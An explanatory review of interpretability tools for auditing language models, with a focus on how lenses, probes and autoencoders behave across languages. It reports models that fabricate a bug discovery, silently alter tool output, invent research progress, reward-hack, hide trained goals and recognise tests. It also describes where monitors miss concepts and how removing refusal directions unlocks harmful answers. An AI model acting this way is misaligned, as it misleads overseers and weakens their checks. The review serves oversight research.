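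In another case, the readouts suggested an explanation that the transcript did not. An auditing program told Claude Opus 4.5 to search for anything it was curious about, and the model chose interpretability research. The program returned invented search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team and released unsafe models. The model left these claims out of its answer and described made-up progress in interpretability. The readouts at the search results contained "fake", "injection", "fraud" and a Chinese character meaning "fake", so the model had apparently taken the results for an attack. Someone reading only the transcript might instead suspect the model of protecting Anthropic. The reviewer would not have thought of the attack explanation on a first reading and considered the case strong evidence that the lens helps generate hypotheses. This explanation accounts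 for the omission better than for the invented progress.

The researchers also examined transcripts from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model failed to find a bug in a piece of software and decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared at the comma where the model changed its plan, and "fake" appeared at the verb "add", before the model's text contained any word related to deception. In another, the model silently replaced a calculator's wrong answer with the right one. "Hiding" appeared before the wrong answer arrived. The researchers attribute this to instructions that described the model's tool calls as private, so a word that suggests guilt can come from the prompt. The reviewer expects many false positives if auditors use the lens to monitor for deception. Single cases also can't show how often "panic" or "hiding" appears when nothing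 is wrong.

### Two models trained to misbehave

Researchers can judge an auditing tool more strictly if they already know what is wrong with the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* therefore includes tests on two models that other researchers had trained to misbehave.

The first model had learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training by cheating, for example by tricking the tests that check its code. It was trained on artificial documents that described such cheats, then on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways. Safety training then made it behave well in chats but not in longer coding tasks.

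The Anthropic researchers compared the model after each stage with a version that had skipped all three. They used 40 ordinary coding prompts, forced each answer to begin with "I", and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" reached the top ten at that position. Such words were essentially absent in the comparison model but appeared often in the other three versions, even when the user only wanted a function to check credit card numbers. None of the versions showed this pattern on prompts unrelated to coding.

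The words were already common after the first stage, before training had rewarded any cheating. Practice on coding tasks made them more common, and safety training made them somewhat less so. Since the model had read documents about cheating, the words' early frequency could reflect that reading as much as any disposition to cheat.

The second model had a hidden goal. It had learned in training that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. It had learned to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. At the start of its answers, "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the top 25 tokens, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden goal. Neither word appeared in the second model with the logit lens, so the audit's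 success depended on which lens was used.

The reviewer was impressed, because human teams had needed a lot of effort to uncover the same goal. But narrow training can make a model represent its training topic all the time, which would make the goal easier to find than one that developed in ordinary training.

The Anthropic researchers do not consider the lens sufficient for monitoring. If a model has practised a harmful behaviour often enough, it might carry it out automatically, without using the concepts that a readout can show. A plan might also depend on a concept that has no token of its own. The researchers could not make sense of some readouts, or tell whether these were noise or content they had failed to recognise.

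### Secrets that a model denies knowing

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared the logit lens with several other auditing tools. They trained models to use a piece of information but deny having it:

| Secret | Model | How the model uses it | Auditor's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word: "gold", "moon" or "flag" | Gemma 2 9B | Gives hints about the word | Name it in one guess |
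| An instruction in Base64, a way of encoding text | Llama 3.3 70B | Follows the instruction, for example by replying in Polish | Describe it in five guesses |
| The user's gender | Gemma 2 9B | Gives advice suited to that gender | Choose between two answers |

The auditor, a smaller language model, received a conversation and the output of one tool. The researchers compared its success rate with and without the tool output. On ordinary prompts, where the answers contained clues, both the logit lens and SAE features helped in most settings. As a control, the researchers took the same readouts from the models before the secret training. These did not help and sometimes misled the auditor, except in the case of the encoded instruction, which the original Llama model could already partly decode.

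Lists of tokens helped more than written descriptions of SAE features, probably because each secret was specific enough to name in a few words. But the tokens could be ambiguous. One tool, which compared hidden states directly with the model's token embeddings, sometimes returned words for both genders. Such a list shows that gender is relevant but not which gender the model is representing.

When the auditor could question the model directly, the best method was prefilling, which needs no access to hidden states. The researchers wrote the beginning of the model's answer, "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. This helped the auditor find the encoded instruction or the user's gender in more than 90% of cases, as did having the model write the user's next message. The logit lens and SAEs helped less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a question without retrieving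 the secret, so its hidden states often do not contain the secret at that point. An auditor who uses a lens should therefore also read states from prompts that require the model to use the secret.

Prefilling worked less well for the secret words because training had strongly suppressed each word's English token. Prefilling was noticeably more effective when it asked for the word in another language, because the model could still express the concept in words that training had not targeted. That result concerns the model's answers, but it gives auditors a reason to search readouts for translations of a suspected secret too.

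Earlier work had made the logit lens look more promising for this task. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) averaged the token probabilities at layer 32 over a model's response, excluded the words the model had written, and often found the secret word near the top. Cywiński and colleagues report that in a draft of their study, tools that read hidden states were unrealistically effective on the secret-word models. The training data consisted almost entirely of conversations about the secret, which biased the hidden states towards it. For the final version, they added at least ten times as much unrelated chat. The same bias could help explain why "reward" appeared on an arithmetic question.

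### Scoring a readout with a word list

Reading thousands of transcripts by hand is impractical, so auditors turn readouts into scores. For evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, the Anthropic researchers used just two words:

score = average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" − average log-probability of 100 unrelated words

The unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar", correct for states that raise the scores of all nouns. The researchers compared the word score with a natural-language autoencoder, a tool that needs more compute and describes a hidden state in sentences. The autoencoder had flagged evaluation awareness at 198 of about 94,000 positions in Opus 4.6 transcripts, or 0.2%. On these 198 positions and 594 unflagged ones, the word score had an AUC of 0.853. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen flagged position scores higher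 than a randomly chosen unflagged one, so guessing would give 0.5.

The score also fell in all 11 sets of test prompts when the researchers rewrote them to look more like real use, and the fall was statistically significant in eight. But the autoencoder's flags come from another interpretive tool and could be wrong. The researchers also acknowledge that "fictional" may score highly in a conversation about novels.

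Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, created a more direct label. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the section sign, §, in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to leave tests out of its written reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from hidden states just before the reasoning began. The lens came from the original model, so it contained no information about the meaning of the sign. The table gives the AUC for two ways of scoring the same states:

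| Prompts | Anthropic's readout | Extended word list, test words minus deployment words |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

With the same model and lens, changing the words moved the median from near chance to moderately useful. The comparison probably exaggerates the gain, because the second score was the best of 22 that the researchers tried. The second score also uses more words and subtracts the score for words about real use.

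Donnelly and colleagues concluded that none of their methods was reliable. The best linear probe had a median AUC of 0.661, and a model trained to answer questions about hidden states reached 0.632. Some of the high values may also be misleading. The BBH prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973, so a tool could score well by detecting the format. The sign also mostly marked exam-style questions. With the standard system prompt, it appeared on 99.7% of questions from the knowledge test MMLU but only 5% of harmful requests from HarmBench. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a lens can detect the kind of suspicion that Claude showed in the blackmail scenario.

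### Chinese tokens on English prompts

Most of the words in these audits were English. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes readouts that the reviewer and two students got from Qwen3.6-27B with their own Jacobian lens. For ambiguous English text, the readouts contained 什么意思 ("what meaning"), 是什么意思 ("what does it mean"), 这句话 ("this sentence") and 是何含义, a more formal "what does it mean". These were the most interesting tokens they found, and an English list would have missed them.

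The tokens appeared after lines of poetry, crossword clues, wordplay and a string of random characters. They were much rarer in Wikipedia articles and mostly disappeared when the researchers made the context clear, for example by writing "A poem:" before a line of verse.

To test whether the tokens mattered, the researchers subtracted the tokens' directions from the hidden states. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the model normally explained the pun. After the subtraction, it praised the nutritional value of eggs. The researchers used two prompts for each of three tasks (recognising puns, continuing rhymes and responding to a request for wordplay) and generated 50 answers per prompt. Another language model judged whether each coherent, relevant answer had recognised the context. Recognition fell in all three tasks, while subtracting a random direction had little or no effect.

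The researchers chose these six prompts because the Chinese tokens were prominent in them, and they picked the published answers by hand. For each prompt and direction, they used the strongest steering that left the answers coherent. Strong steering can impair a model in ways that are hard to notice, and comparing against a random direction does not rule out every kind of damage.

Removing the state's component along the Chinese directions had almost no effect. Removal sets that component to zero, while subtraction can make it negative. The result is therefore better evidence that these directions can influence the model's interpretation than that the model normally depends on them. The researchers suggest instead that the lens finds only an approximate direction, so removal leaves part of the true direction behind.

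Follow-up experiments by the same group found 大概率 ("most likely") on open-ended questions such as "John ran out of pencils. Where did he go to get more?" Qwen usually offered several possibilities, and gave a single answer less than 12% of the time on five such prompts. Steering against 大概率 made single answers much more common, but steering against a random token did not. An auditor who searched for uncertainty using only "maybe" and "probably" would have missed this token.

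Such tokens seem uncommon. An automated search through text from many sources found mostly tokens that were predictable from the text, and only a handful of the others held up on closer inspection.

A readout sometimes shows no trace of a language that later matters. In one Opus 4.6 transcript, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how an automated investigator examined the case. One question was whether the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker before the word "vodka". Using the Jacobian lens, the investigator found no specifically Russian tokens that early and answered no. It scored 6.0 out of 10 on the case with the lens and 9.9 with the natural-language autoencoder. The comparison favoured the autoencoder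 because the correct answers came from its own readings, and the lens showed only the top 25 tokens at one layer. Still, an auditor who relied on that list would have had no warning of the switch to Russian.

### Four errors and how to notice them

Each of the following errors leaves a different sign:

| Error | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is listed in a language the reviewer does not search | Many top tokens match nothing on the list, often in another script | Translate all the top tokens before searching |
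| A word has the same spelling in another language | One token causes most of the alarms, without related words near it | Run the list on harmless text in each language |
| The task does not use the listed concept | The answer stays the same when the concept's direction changes | Swap or steer the concept and compare with a control |
| The concept has no single token | Fragments, or familiar words that do not fit the context | Use a lens with directions for whole words or phrases |

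Missing a token in another language does no harm if the readout also shows the same idea in the reviewer's own language. In the case of the invented search results, English words for "fake" appeared beside the Chinese one. The tokens 什么意思 and 大概率 are riskier because a reviewer may not expect them in an English conversation. A list that works with one fitted lens may fail with another because the text used to fit the lens can change the language of the top tokens.

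Shared spellings cause the opposite problem, false alarms. Suppose a monitor for threats to life searches for "die". Because *die* is also a German word for "the", the monitor could raise an alarm on almost any German text. A real threat would probably also bring up "death" or "kill", which would help a reviewer tell the two apart. The list of 28 test-related tokens has a similar weakness within English, because "bench" can be the start of "benchmark" or the word for a seat.

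The word "Spanish" in Claude's readouts, which mattered for only two of four kinds of task, is an example of the third error. An intervention can expose this error, but it can also miss a concept that matters. When Qwen had to find the least common multiple of two numbers, the readout contained "gcd", short for "greatest common divisor", but steering with the lens's direction for "gcd" did not reveal a causal role. The researchers then estimated directions for particular values of the divisor from the model's hidden states. When they replaced the value 9 with 3 for the numbers 27 and 90, the model's answer changed from 270 (27 × 90 / 9) to 810 (27 × 90 / 3), as expected if the model divides the product of the two numbers by their greatest common divisor. The token had therefore correctly indicated the method, even though steering with its direction did not show this.

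*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that the Jacobian lens ranks only single tokens, so it can't rank "blackmail", which isn't a single token in Claude's vocabulary. At one position in the blackmail scenario, the Jacobian lens returned the fragments "black" and "ext", while the template lens, which has directions for about 12,700 whole words, returned "blackmail". The Anthropic researchers also tested both lenses on 126 questions with an unstated intermediate concept of one to four tokens. The Jacobian lens became much less successful as the concepts got longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length.

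Another of their methods, the oracle lens, describes a state in short phrases without needing a predefined list. At the closing line of an email in the same scenario, it produced "blackmail him by revealing". It requires training two extra models, so an auditor would more likely use it on a few suspicious positions than on every transcript.

### Adding a second language to the list

Searching in two languages can help an auditor find more instances of a dangerous concept, but it can also raise more false alarms. Suppose a model represents such a concept at 200 positions in a set of transcripts. The readout shows it in English only at 90 positions, in Chinese only at 60, in both languages at 30 and in neither at 20. An auditor using an English list would find 90 + 30 = 120 positions, while one using a list in both languages would find 90 + 60 + 30 = 180. Suppose also that the English list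 produces 100 false alarms and the longer list produces 180.

| Word list | True positions found | False alarms | Positions to review | Share of alarms that are real (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 120 of 200 (60%) | 100 | 220 | 55% |
| English and Chinese | 180 of 200 (90%) | 180 | 360 | 50% |

Overall precision falls only slightly, from about 55% to 50%, but of the 140 positions the longer list adds, only 60 (43%) are real. Auditors therefore review about 1.3 more false alarms for each additional discovery. For a concept as serious as sabotage, most auditors would accept that. Requiring a match in both languages would reduce false alarms, but would find only 30 of the 200 positions.

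Both lists are less precise when the concept is rarer. If the auditor adds enough harmless text to multiply the false alarms by ten, with no new true cases, the English list raises 1,000 false alarms and the longer list 1,800. Precision falls to about 11% and 9%. The longer list still finds 60 more cases, but the auditor has to review 860 more positions. These conditions are closer to real monitoring, where the concept may be present at only a fraction of a percent of positions.

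The auditor also needs a way to identify the 200 true positions without using the word list, such as the section sign Donnelly and colleagues used. If the auditor had labelled positions by looking for English words, they would have found only 120. The English list would then have appeared to find every case, and the 60 Chinese-only discoveries would have counted as false alarms.

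## Detecting safety-relevant states across languages without token lists

A word list can miss a concept that appears in a language the auditor did not search. Instead of using a list, auditors can collect prompts with and without the property they care about, such as harmfulness, and find a direction in activation space that separates the two groups. But researchers usually collect these prompts in English, so the direction may also fail in other languages.

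### Fitting a direction and moving it to another language

The simplest method compares two averages. A researcher runs harmful and harmless requests through the model, takes the hidden state at a fixed position near the end of each prompt, and computes

v = average h for harmful requests − average h for harmless requests

The dot product of v with a new hidden state gives that prompt a score. A linear probe also scores prompts along a single direction, but logistic regression chooses its weights w and offset b to predict the labels as well as possible:

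probability of harmful = σ(w · h + b)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

To measure transfer, researchers fit the direction on English prompts and apply it unchanged to translations. They usually report the AUC, which depends only on how the prompts rank, so a high AUC does not guarantee that an alarm threshold set on English will work in another language. Suppose harmful requests in English score 6 to 10 and harmless ones 0 to 4, so the auditor sets the threshold at 5. If harmful requests in Khmer score 3 to 4.5 and harmless ones 0 to 2, the AUC is a perfect 1 in both languages, but the alarm misses every harmful Khmer request.

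As a causal test, researchers can also add or remove the direction and count how many harmful requests the model then answers.

### Refusal directions in 17 languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran this causal test in 14 languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They machine-translated English prompts and fitted each language's direction on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. Removing the English direction made the models answer far more harmful requests in the other languages too. Removing directions fitted on German, Chinese or Thai had much the same effect, and the directions for different languages were roughly parallel.

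Gemma-2-9B answered 57% of harmful requests in Yoruba before any intervention, compared with 0.4% in English. Adding the English direction lowered the Yoruba rate only to 28%, while the rate in most other languages fell to zero.

The method still relied partly on the vocabulary. To choose the best direction from many layers and positions, Wang and colleagues measured refusal by the probability of opening tokens such as "Sorry", using a separate token list for each language.

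*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik because Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language (one with little digital text and few language tools) in the original set. Qwen2.5-14B answered 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction reduced these rates to 1%, 41% and 43%.

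Removing a direction could not raise the Bashkir and Tajik figures much further, so Ivanova measured the change as a share of the rise still possible:

effect = (rate after removal − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

The Belarusian direction worked well on most languages. The Bashkir direction had an effect of −1.30 on Bashkir, and the Tajik direction had no effect on Tajik. The −1.30 overstates the change because it is a fall of about 16 percentage points divided by the 12 points that remained. A likely reason for both failures is that the model rarely refuses in these languages, so the difference between harmful and harmless prompts contains little refusal.

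### Harmfulness probes and the choice of harmless prompts

A model may answer a harmful request because it does not represent the harm, or because it represents the harm but does not refuse. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argued in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that the second explanation covers many cases. The three models they tested refused 88% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, but only 44% in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Yet a direction fitted on the high-resource languages separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages.

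Harmful prompts scored lower in the low-resource languages, as in the Khmer example. One or two labelled examples of each kind in the target language often improved the threshold. Adding the direction to the hidden states also restored many refusals, although it had to be added more strongly for low-resource languages.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found much less transfer in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They computed the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in each language and measured how much of the English difference it retained. The figure was below 10% for nearly every pair of language and model, and sometimes negative. Swahili in Llama was the exception, at 27%.

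Both studies included Amharic and Swahili and read Qwen2.5 at almost the same layer, so the layer is unlikely to explain why their results conflict. Aziz and colleagues fitted their direction on ten languages pooled together, while Oppong and colleagues used English alone. Oppong and colleagues also used different prompts, consisting of questions that native speakers had corrected and versions adapted to local culture. The adaptation mattered little, since the directions for literal and adapted prompts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

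Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, showed how much the choice of prompts can matter. They fitted English probes for two tests of 450 prompts each. In the easy test, the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets and also differed in length and phrasing. In the hard test, both came from XSTest, a dataset in which safe requests resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The table gives the AUC for eight of the ten languages:

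| Language | Script | Easy test, Qwen2.5-7B | Hard test, Qwen2.5-7B | Hard test, Aya-Expanse-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Spanish | Latin | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | Chinese | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.974 |
| Arabic | Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | Latin | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
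| Amharic | Ge'ez | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

An auditor who ran only the easy test would have approved the probe for every language, but on the hard test it performed close to chance in Amharic. Script does not explain the pattern, because performance fell only a little in Mandarin, Arabic and Hindi but a lot in Swahili, which uses Latin letters.

Translation quality is not enough to explain this either. Telugu and Arabic prompts matched the originals about equally well when translated back into English, but the AUC fell by 0.21 for Telugu and 0.04 for Arabic. The check is imperfect because the same program translated in both directions and could have reversed its own errors. Tokenization may contribute, but Hindi and Amharic prompts needed similar numbers of tokens in Qwen and had very different results. With nine target languages, Balani and Panda could not separate the effect of tokenization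 from that of scarce training data.

Their paper also describes the 200 prompts in the harmful group as safe requests, although XSTest's contrast prompts are the unsafe ones. The labels are worth checking before building on the figures.

### Whether the probe or the model is at fault

A low AUC could mean that the English probe uses the wrong direction for that language or that the model barely represents harmfulness in it. To distinguish these cases, a researcher can fit a second probe on examples in the target language. If it succeeds where the English probe fails, the model represents harmfulness along a different direction. If both fail, the model may lack the information at that layer or hold it in a form that no linear probe can detect. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) uses probes fitted in each language in this way to test whether a model holds information about a claim's truth that its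 answer does not reflect.

Balani and Panda did not run this control. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) fitted harmfulness probes within each of 18 languages and found that they stayed accurate except in the lowest-resource ones, with Yoruba and Zulu near chance in the late layers. For those two languages, the model's poor performance in the language is more likely to be the cause of the drop. For Swahili, where the probes had an AUC of at least 0.85 in the same two models that Balani and Panda used, the English direction may cause part of the drop. The two studies used different prompts, so this comparison is only suggestive.

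### Probes for deception and hallucination

Deception probes have had far less testing outside English. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, fitted a probe on English lies about capital cities and reported an AUC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. All four languages are well-resourced, and the model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was small. The model lied only because the prompt told it to play a role. Nyoma matched the lengths of honest and dishonest prompts, but a probe that detected the role-play instruction would also get a perfect score. In a separate experiment that used different instructions for training and testing, the average AUC within a model family was 0.87.

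*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares probes for different types of deception, but it used only English and leaves open whether the probes work in other languages. Even within one language, a probe can miss types of lie missing from its training examples. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B failed to detect sycophantic lies, which a model tells to please the user, unless they were trained on examples of such lies.

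A model that hallucinates states something false without necessarily intending to deceive. At least one study has tested probes for hallucination on mixed-language text. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), researchers fitted probes on Hindi or English and tested them on Hinglish, a mixture of the two. They accepted conditions with as few as five examples of one class, so some results may be unstable.

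### Tools that describe hidden states in sentences

Unlike a probe, which can answer only the question its labels define, an activation oracle can answer many questions about a hidden state in ordinary language. The oracle is usually a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Researchers write a prompt containing placeholder tokens and a question, then insert hidden states at the placeholder positions (*Activation Oracles*, 2025). The oracle learns from examples with known answers, such as which words came before or after the hidden state's position in the text, or what the system prompt said.

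A natural language autoencoder is trained without such answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one made from two copies of the model. One copy writes a description of a hidden state, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Both copies were first trained on summaries written by Claude. Further training rewarded descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the hidden state with a small squared error. The trained autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the hidden states.

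The descriptions are normally in English. When the researchers translated them into French, the second copy rebuilt the hidden states almost as well, which suggests that the descriptions do not rely on a code hidden in the English wording. This test changed only the language of the descriptions, so it does not show how well the tool handles non-English input.

No published test appears to compare the accuracy of either tool on the same content in English and another language. A few results for autoencoders come close:

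- *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a test in which the tool must reveal a writer's native language, one of nine, but all the essays are in English.
- Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts in which Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The descriptions mentioned the coming language well before the switch and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.
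- The same researchers ran the tool on MMMLU, a multilingual exam, where one description mentioned "Hausa/Yoruba" question conventions. They were measuring whether the model recognised a test, not whether the tool understood Yoruba.

Errors can be hard to spot because the descriptions are fluent. For text about Korean historical records, the autoencoder named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. An auditor who cannot read the original language would have trouble checking even the themes.

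*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes activation oracles that fail to name particular concepts even when the hidden state contains them. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that an oracle's written confidence poorly predicts whether it is right.

It is also unclear what a good description proves. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which descriptions picked out the right hidden state from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same states. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses the objection that a tool may only reconstruct the text the model is reading. Given a Hindi prompt, the tool could produce a good English paraphrase that reveals nothing about what the model is doing with the prompt.

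### English explanations of Hindi and Bengali inputs

A related study, *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, May 2026), tested the explanations that models give of their own answers. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had to label texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, copy the words that supported each label, and explain the choice in either the language of the text or English.

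The researchers compared the copied words with those that human annotators had marked. To test faithfulness, they masked the copied words and checked whether the label changed. The share of cases in which it did is called comprehensiveness. A low value means that the model could reach the same answer without the evidence it cited. These are the results for Qwen:

| Task | Language | Comprehensiveness, own language | Comprehensiveness, English | Human agreement, own language | Human agreement, English |
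|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | Hindi | 0.719 | 0.461 | 0.417 | 0.467 |
| Logical inference | Bengali | 0.488 | 0.419 | 0.375 | 0.507 |
| Fact-checking | Hindi | 0.579 | 0.101 | 0.197 | 0.243 |
| Fact-checking | Bengali | 0.356 | 0.172 | 0.207 | 0.238 |
| Hate speech | Hindi | 0.616 | 0.567 | 0.354 | 0.290 |
| Hate speech | Bengali | 0.668 | 0.613 | 0.359 | 0.280 |

For inference and fact-checking, English explanations came with evidence that looked better to people but mattered less to the answer. For hate speech, the evidence was worse on both measures, perhaps because slang and cultural references were lost. Comprehensiveness, which measures how much the evidence matters to the answer, fell in all 24 combinations of task, language and model. The drop was statistically significant in 19, and most of the exceptions were in Bengali. Accuracy changed by no more than one percentage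 point, so the models had not become worse at the tasks.

Agreement with the human annotations did not always rise, even on the inference task. For Hindi, Llama's score fell from 0.545 to 0.509. The measure may also favour English, because the annotators worked on the original English texts and the researchers then translated their annotations.

Banerjee and colleagues did not test activation oracles or autoencoders, which read hidden states directly, but their result is still a reason not to judge an English description of a Hindi hidden state by how convincing it sounds. With the autoencoder, researchers can run a similar check by editing the description, rebuilding the hidden state from both versions, and steering the model with the difference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", which worked about half the time.

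### Cost, coverage and typical errors

| | Token readout | Linear probe | Oracle or autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | None for the logit lens; about 11 GPU-hours for a 100-text Jacobian lens on a 9-billion-parameter model | A few hundred labelled prompts, with one pass through the model for each | Fine-tuning one copy of the model for an oracle, or two for an autoencoder |
| What it can find | Concepts with suitable tokens | The property in the labels | In principle, anything it can put into words |
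| Evidence outside English | Many studies of latent language, few audits | Good for harmfulness and refusal, thin for deception | No direct test of accuracy |
| Typical error | Wrong language or missing token | Reacts to wording, or has the wrong threshold | Invented details, or a paraphrase of the input |

Probes take the least compute to monitor a known risk. Balani and Panda ran their models on a single Nvidia T4, a modest GPU, and scoring another hidden state takes only one dot product. Token readouts are better for finding something the auditor did not expect, as with the Chinese tokens in Qwen. Sentence-writing tools can also do this, but they have to generate text for every hidden state they describe. According to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, training a new tool for each fine-tuned copy of a model takes more resources than the audit itself.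 When existing tools were reused on copies trained to hide a secret word, their descriptions contained the word at only 14% to 27% of positions.

An auditor working in a language such as Telugu would benefit from a few dozen harmful and harmless requests, provided a native speaker writes both kinds in similar wording. The auditor could use some to reset the probe's threshold and the rest to test it. The auditor could also use the held-out requests to measure how often a token list or a written description misses the harm.
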